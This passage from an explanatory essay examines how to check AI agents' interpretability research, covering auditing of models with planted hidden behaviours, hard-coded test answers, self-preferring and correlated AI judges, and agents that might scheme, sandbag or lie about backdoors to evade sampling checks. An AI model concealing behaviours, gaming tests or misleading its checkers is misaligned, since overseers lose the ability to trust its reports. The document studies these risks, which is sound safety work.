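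Some of that gap comes from the set-up. The agents could measure activations but couldn't try steering before they submitted, while some of the reference features came from a public list of steering presets, which people had chosen partly because they steer well. The result is good evidence that a selective feature won't necessarily steer well, but weaker evidence that agents are bad at finding features that do. A fairer test would let the agents try steering during the search.

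The agents made mistakes they could have caught with the numbers they had. In one run, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese that reached 3.81 on its own Portuguese sentence but 4.50 on the English translation. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that reached 70.25 on a patient history containing no symptoms, and treated this as negligible in its report. Opus 5 did much better with a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", saw that these activated the feature too, concluded that it detected the letters "cat", and rejected it.

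The comparison with enzymes fails because steering is a less direct test. In the enzyme assays, glutamate either appeared or it didn't. Steering adds a direction at a strength the network may never produce on its own, so success shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the network normally uses it that way. Steering can also fail when the explanation is correct. A feature that helps the model recognise Portuguese in a question might not make it answer in Portuguese, even though "responds to Portuguese" is a correct explanation of the feature.

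The steering score also ignores damage to the rest of the output. For property listings, Kimi K3 accepted a broader feature than some other agents. That feature steered more strongly, but the share of outputs that broke down rose from 32.5% to 52.5%. Tests can also give conflicting results for a single feature. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese separated the test texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference, but its average rank among all features on Portuguese texts was about 49 times lower than the reference's. Someone has to decide which test matters for the claim being made.

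Activation patching is closer to an enzyme assay, because it uses outputs that the network really produces. But several explanations can fit its results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example, in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either component alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. So "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all fit. To tell them apart, a researcher has to set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which rules out "B does it", and the same test on B rules out "A does it". In a large network, nobody knows in advance which combinations to try. GPT-2 small's backup heads are a real example of this problem.

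### Good explanations of random networks

The salmon in that title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by applying their method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

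In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the real and random versions. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model, Llama 3.1, explain each one from the texts that activated it most.

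An explanation's score measures how well it predicts which words activate a feature. Llama reads passages with certain words marked and, using only the explanation, judges whether those words activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. In a control where every word got fresh random numbers each time it appeared, the scores were near chance.

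The explanations of the random networks may have been correct. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern, so a feature might respond only to "river". An explanation saying so would be correct, but it wouldn't describe anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues found that most features in random networks respond to one word or a few, while features in later layers of trained networks respond to a wider range. Counting the words that activate a feature therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than the explanation scores do.

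*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test like the one with random gene sets, but with B random copies of the network:

P = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible P value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test can need little computation. In one experiment, simple classifiers tried to read from the internal activity of BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than they did on 100 random copies of BERT. Many researchers would have concluded from the first result alone that BERT represents sentiment.

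However, a trained network can pass this test. Classifiers predicted the location of places clearly better from the last layers of Pythia-160M than from the random versions of the network.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the tool instead of the network. In one version, they let each direction in a sparse autoencoder move only a little from its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones. Across the versions they tried, explanations scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and a test of targeted edits to the model gave 0.73, compared with 0.72. The restriction is looser than it sounds, though. It requires each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can stay within this limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a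 real concept that was initially unrelated to it. The result shows that a large handicap barely changes the usual scores, but the restricted autoencoders still had room to learn something.

Even a comparison between two explanations needs a null model. Haklay and colleagues found no clear benefit from repeated experiments, whereas Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that their agent's revised explanations usually beat its first attempt. A revised version ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The agent made up to four revisions of each explanation. If it made all four and the five versions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The chance level is lower where the agent stopped after fewer revisions. Against the 80% baseline, the Gemini and Claude results are about what chance would produce,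 and GPT-4o mini's first attempts won nearly twice as often as expected by chance. The overall percentages therefore don't show that revising helps, although some revisions were real improvements. For one feature, the first explanation mentioned troubleshooting but missed that the texts were in informal French, which all four revisions included.

MechEvalAgent, the automated reviewer that Bai and colleagues built, checks an agent's report, code and data for coherence, reproducibility and generalisability. Work is *coherent* if its conclusions follow from the experiments the agent ran, *reproducible* if someone else can get the same results, and *generalisable* if the findings hold in new cases. Each check would catch some of the errors in this section. A coherence check should show that a "Portuguese" feature responds more strongly to English, and a test on new text would have exposed the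 problem with the 42% label. But an explanation of a random network could pass all three checks. The claim "This feature responds to 'river'" could follow from the data, be reproducible and hold for new texts even if the network were random, so a reviewer would also need a random network for comparison.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave in a particular way and ask an agent to identify the misbehaviour. The researchers know the correct answer, and the agent can't have memorised it because the model is new. This test is more like CASP than rediscovering published circuits is.

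For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

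| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words in the model's mouth, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without examining the model's internals. One of the model's behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confessing.

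The effect of tools that look inside the model depended on how the researchers had trained it. When they trained it on documents and used the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they used conversations instead of documents, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confessing, the agent did about 3.5 to 4 points worse with internal tools than without them.

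Internal tools did help in some cases. When one model was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features and 14 with Activation Oracles. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that only sample text.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often fail to use good evidence. One model secretly cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong hint, but agents kept asking general questions about code. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time on these false leads. This is another way steering can mislead, since a confession looks like the most direct evidence an auditor could get.

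The planted answers are less like CASP's in two respects. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that may make the behaviour easier to find than a fault that developed gradually. The original Llama model also has faults, and an agent that found one of those would get no credit. With ten guesses, an agent may also sometimes be right by luck, especially about common faults such as flattery. Running the agent on an unaltered model and counting how often its guesses matched a planted behaviour would measure how often this happens.

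More recent work suggests that the value of internal tools also depends on which behaviour the agent is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and gave an auditing agent 15 turns to find them. Each use of an internal tool took two turns. All three internal tools helped the agent find biases about race, but for biases about age, steering lowered its recovery score by 0.21. A company that tested its auditing tools only on racial bias would overestimate how well they work.

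### Behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts, rather than planting it, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model was asked to explain a function that picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the range of results as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". After an agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

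Measuring the effect of each such edit gives a known answer, as in CASP. The researchers showed a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity: Activation Oracles, sparse autoencoder features, or a system that describes the activity in plain language.

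None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two models in the main test. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool. Karvonen also led the work on Activation Oracles, so the result can't be blamed on critics misusing somebody else's method. The tools changed the agents' answers, but the helpful changes and the misleading ones cancelled out. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever included a claim that one caused the other. The plain-language descriptions included such a claim for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

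This is a serious result for anyone who hopes that agents will understand models better by reading the models' internal activity, but it doesn't cover every internal tool. The researchers excluded steering and patching, because an agent that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also asked only which changes to a prompt would change the behaviour, and the obvious way to find out is to edit the prompt. A full investigation of that kind costs only a dollar or two. Editing a prompt can't show by itself whether head 9.9 copies names, so researchers still need internal tools and other kinds of tests for claims about a network's internals.

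## What happens to each arrangement if the machine's errors are shared or deliberate?

Adam had no stake in its results, and yeast does not react to being studied. Interpretability research differs in both respects. Developers train language models partly to give answers that people or other models rate highly, so an agent may have learned to write explanations that please a judge, whether or not they are true. The agent may also closely resemble the network it studies. That was hardly an issue for head 9.9, because Haklay and colleagues had a Claude model study the much older GPT-2 small, and GPT-5, from a different developer than Claude, did the marking. But a company examining its newest model will probably use its best agent, which may be a copy of that model.

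This creates two problems. The agent and its checker may make the same honest mistake, or the agent may mislead people on purpose.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims about a network and 200 of them are false, which is roughly the error rate that experts found in Kosmos's reports. Another AI model checks the claims. It accepts all the true ones and misses a fifth of the false ones at random, so the number of false claims that get through is

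200 × 0.2 = 40

Now suppose the checker is also blind to half of the false claims, because both models learned the same misconceptions in training. Those 100 all pass, along with a fifth of the other 100:

100 + 100 × 0.2 = 120

The share of accepted claims that are false rises from 4.8% (40 of 840) to 13% (120 of 920). A second checker would normally cut the 40 false claims to 8. But if it has the same blind spot as the first, it only cuts the 120 false claims to 104, and no number of such checkers will get below 100.

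Training the agent to satisfy the checker could hide the problem completely. The agent would gradually stop making the mistakes that the checker catches and keep making the others. Eventually the checker would approve everything, while 100 false claims remained. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the same argument about human reviewers in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They expect training on people's approval to concentrate an agent's errors where reviewers are least likely to look.

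The blind spot of one half is invented, but AI judges do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. That sounds low, but a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors.

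Using judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do models that are individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts on 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.)

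Even a different kind of automated judge may not err independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were correlated with those of a separate type of judging software. Some of these may not be errors, because human raters disagreed about some of the answers, and two machines that contradict a human label may both be right.

None of these studies tested models as judges of interpretability claims, and such judges can share errors in another way. Two models trained on the paper about the Mary circuit could agree about what an attention head does because both memorized the paper's label for it.

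### Models that prefer their own answers

A checker could also be biased towards work like its own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this preference more exactly. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written which. A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one, so the team compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

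bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average while the other judges put them at about 4.7. The weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, gave its own answers low ranks, but these were still a third of a place too high.

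The bias likely arises because the same training shapes both how a model answers and which answers it rates highly. The model doesn't seem to favor answers because they are labeled as its own, since the bias shrank slightly when the researchers revealed who had written each answer.

If so, models should favour their close relatives too. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say they can't separate this from self-preference, since half of those rankings are of a model's own answers. But if models favoured only themselves, the average would be only about 0.6 places, because their rankings of a relative's answers would be neutral. The higher figure suggests that a model also favours its relative's answers, by roughly one place. Other evidence on families is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference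 Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found a preference in nine of 12 pairings between Qwen-based models, but 12 coin tosses give at least nine heads about 7% of the time.

Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers in Ansari's study, so nobody knows whose rankings are closest to the truth. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that self-preference is as common as it looks. A model that gets a hard problem wrong may accept its own answer because it often can't tell right answers to that problem from wrong ones. Allowing for this removed nearly all the measured self-preference on a set of maths problems, but on a broad multiple-choice test, 7 of 11 models still had a significant preference for their own answers.

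When one copy of a model checks another, missing an error because the model can't recognise it is as much of a problem as missing it because the model favours its own answers. If a model accepts wrong answers on exactly the problems it gets wrong, it has the blind spot in the arithmetic above.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models judge pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and found that more capable models were often no less biased toward their own answers. Having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. This is worth doing because it only takes a change of instructions, but most of the bias remains.

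### A clean sample of 59

People could avoid AI judges by checking a random sample of the claims themselves. If 5% of an agent's claims are false, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones are all true is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If people check 59 claims and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. This works for any accidental mistakes the checkers can recognise.

It works badly against an agent that misleads people on purpose, because one false claim may be enough. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 claims are true and the other says, falsely, that the model has no backdoor. The chance that the sample includes that claim is

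59 / 1,000 = 5.9%

People would have to check 950 claims to have a 95% chance of including it. The sample still supports the correct conclusion that the error rate is below 5%, but the error rate is the wrong measure when a single claim could cause most of the harm.

A good track record has the same weakness. Suppose there's a 1% chance that an agent is accurate about routine matters but would lie about something important. An honest agent would produce the same correct routine results, so the probability is still 1% after 59 or 5,900 of them.

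Choosing the claims by importance would be better. If the decision to release a model depends on 20 of the 1,000 claims, people can check all 20 in about a third of the time that the random sample takes. But they have to know which 20 those are, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks the key results, people have to trust its choice instead.

### How far each arrangement relies on good faith

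The four trust arrangements differ a great deal in how much they rely on the machine's honesty. In order, from least to most:

| Arrangement | If the agent and an AI checker share a mistake | If the agent misleads on purpose | Reliance on good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small program checks every step | A wrong step still fails | A false proof still fails, if the statement is right | Hardly any |
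| People test each proposal | The experiment can contradict both | People can trust a test they run themselves, but the agent chose what to propose | Some |
| People understand the answer | People can notice, if they learned the subject elsewhere | People may be relying on the agent's own explanations | Some, or a lot if the agent is their teacher |
| The machine experiments and people confirm a sample | A direct test can reveal common mistakes | A single important falsehood will probably escape | Most |

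A proof checker such as Lean's kernel shares no training with the agent, and its check of a proof doesn't depend on the agent's good faith. If the agent also writes the specification, its good faith does matter, and people have to read the specification closely for mistakes and deliberate loopholes.

Direct tests come next because the agent's errors don't change how the thing under test behaves. If every language model wrongly predicted that a certain protein makes glutamate, the protein still wouldn't produce any in a test tube. Activation patching has some of this advantage, since ordinary software does the patching and the arithmetic. But an agent that picks the sentences and interprets the results has much more influence over the conclusion than Adam had over the enzyme assays. Unlike a protein, a capable model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

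The robot-scientist arrangement comes last only if people rely on samples and track records alone. A complete log like Adam's would improve it considerably if separate software kept the log and the agent couldn't edit it. People could then check automatically that every experiment in a report took place, though they couldn't tell from the log whether the agent had interpreted the experiments honestly.

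### Can people still delegate the research safely?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that people have a real chance of doing so. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, and Carlsmith counts much of interpretability as part of it.

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A manager who reviews an employee's code may be able to catch accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones. The review is enough if the manager also has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything. With AI, that reason could come from studying how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to harder ones they can't, and from tools that reveal what the model is trying to do.

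Interpretability is one of those tools, so an agent that does interpretability research may help produce the evidence that people should trust it. People can reduce this circularity by starting with agents too weak to deceive them and by running the direct tests themselves, but it is still a reason to be stricter about interpretability than about most other research.

Carlsmith also argues that some research is much easier to check. Experiments keep correcting physicists and biologists, so they have a good record of recognising sound work, better than that of philosophers and futurists, who mostly have to think and argue. Interpretability is largely experimental, so on this argument it should be among the safer kinds of alignment research to delegate, and agents could then use it to develop better checks for the other kinds.

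The hardest case is *scheming*, in which an AI secretly works towards a goal of its own. Carlsmith sees three ways to delegate research despite this risk. Scheming might not arise in the models that do the work, especially if they have short, limited tasks. People might detect or prevent it. Or they might get useful work even from a scheming model by checking everything it produces very strictly, an option Carlsmith calls "quite scary". Strict checking also can't make a model do its best, so a scheming model could withhold good research.

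Bowkis and colleagues doubt that delegation is safe even without scheming. Their main worry is about putting many results together. Imagine that ten papers by agents each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose people start at 50% and each paper halves the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there's a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. Then the probability is

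0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or 5%, about fifty times as high, without a mistake in any single paper. Agents with the same training are likely to share such assumptions, and they can write far more papers than people can compare.

Other sciences usually correct errors like this eventually. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a company that wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith agrees that there might be no second attempt, and that combining results into a verdict on safety is partly a matter of judgement that no experiment settles.

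So the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Carlsmith is more persuasive about individual claims, such as what attention head 9.9 does, because other researchers can repeat the patching experiment. Bowkis and colleagues are more persuasive about combining a thousand such claims into the conclusion "this model has no hidden goals". That conclusion is a synthesis, the kind of statement Kosmos got wrong most often.

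For now, people can still catch many of the agents' errors, and agents aren't yet as good as the best researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had just published, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gains. There is therefore some time left to find out how well the checks work.

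Carlsmith suggests testing oversight methods by deliberately planting mistakes and counting how many get through. If people added 50 false claims to the agent's 1,000, the independent checker in the earlier example would pass about 10 of the planted claims, and the checker with the blind spot would pass about 30. The count is informative only if the planted mistakes resemble the agent's own. People tend to invent mistakes that people would notice, so it would be better to use real errors that researchers found only later, as long as neither the agent nor the checker has read the corrections.
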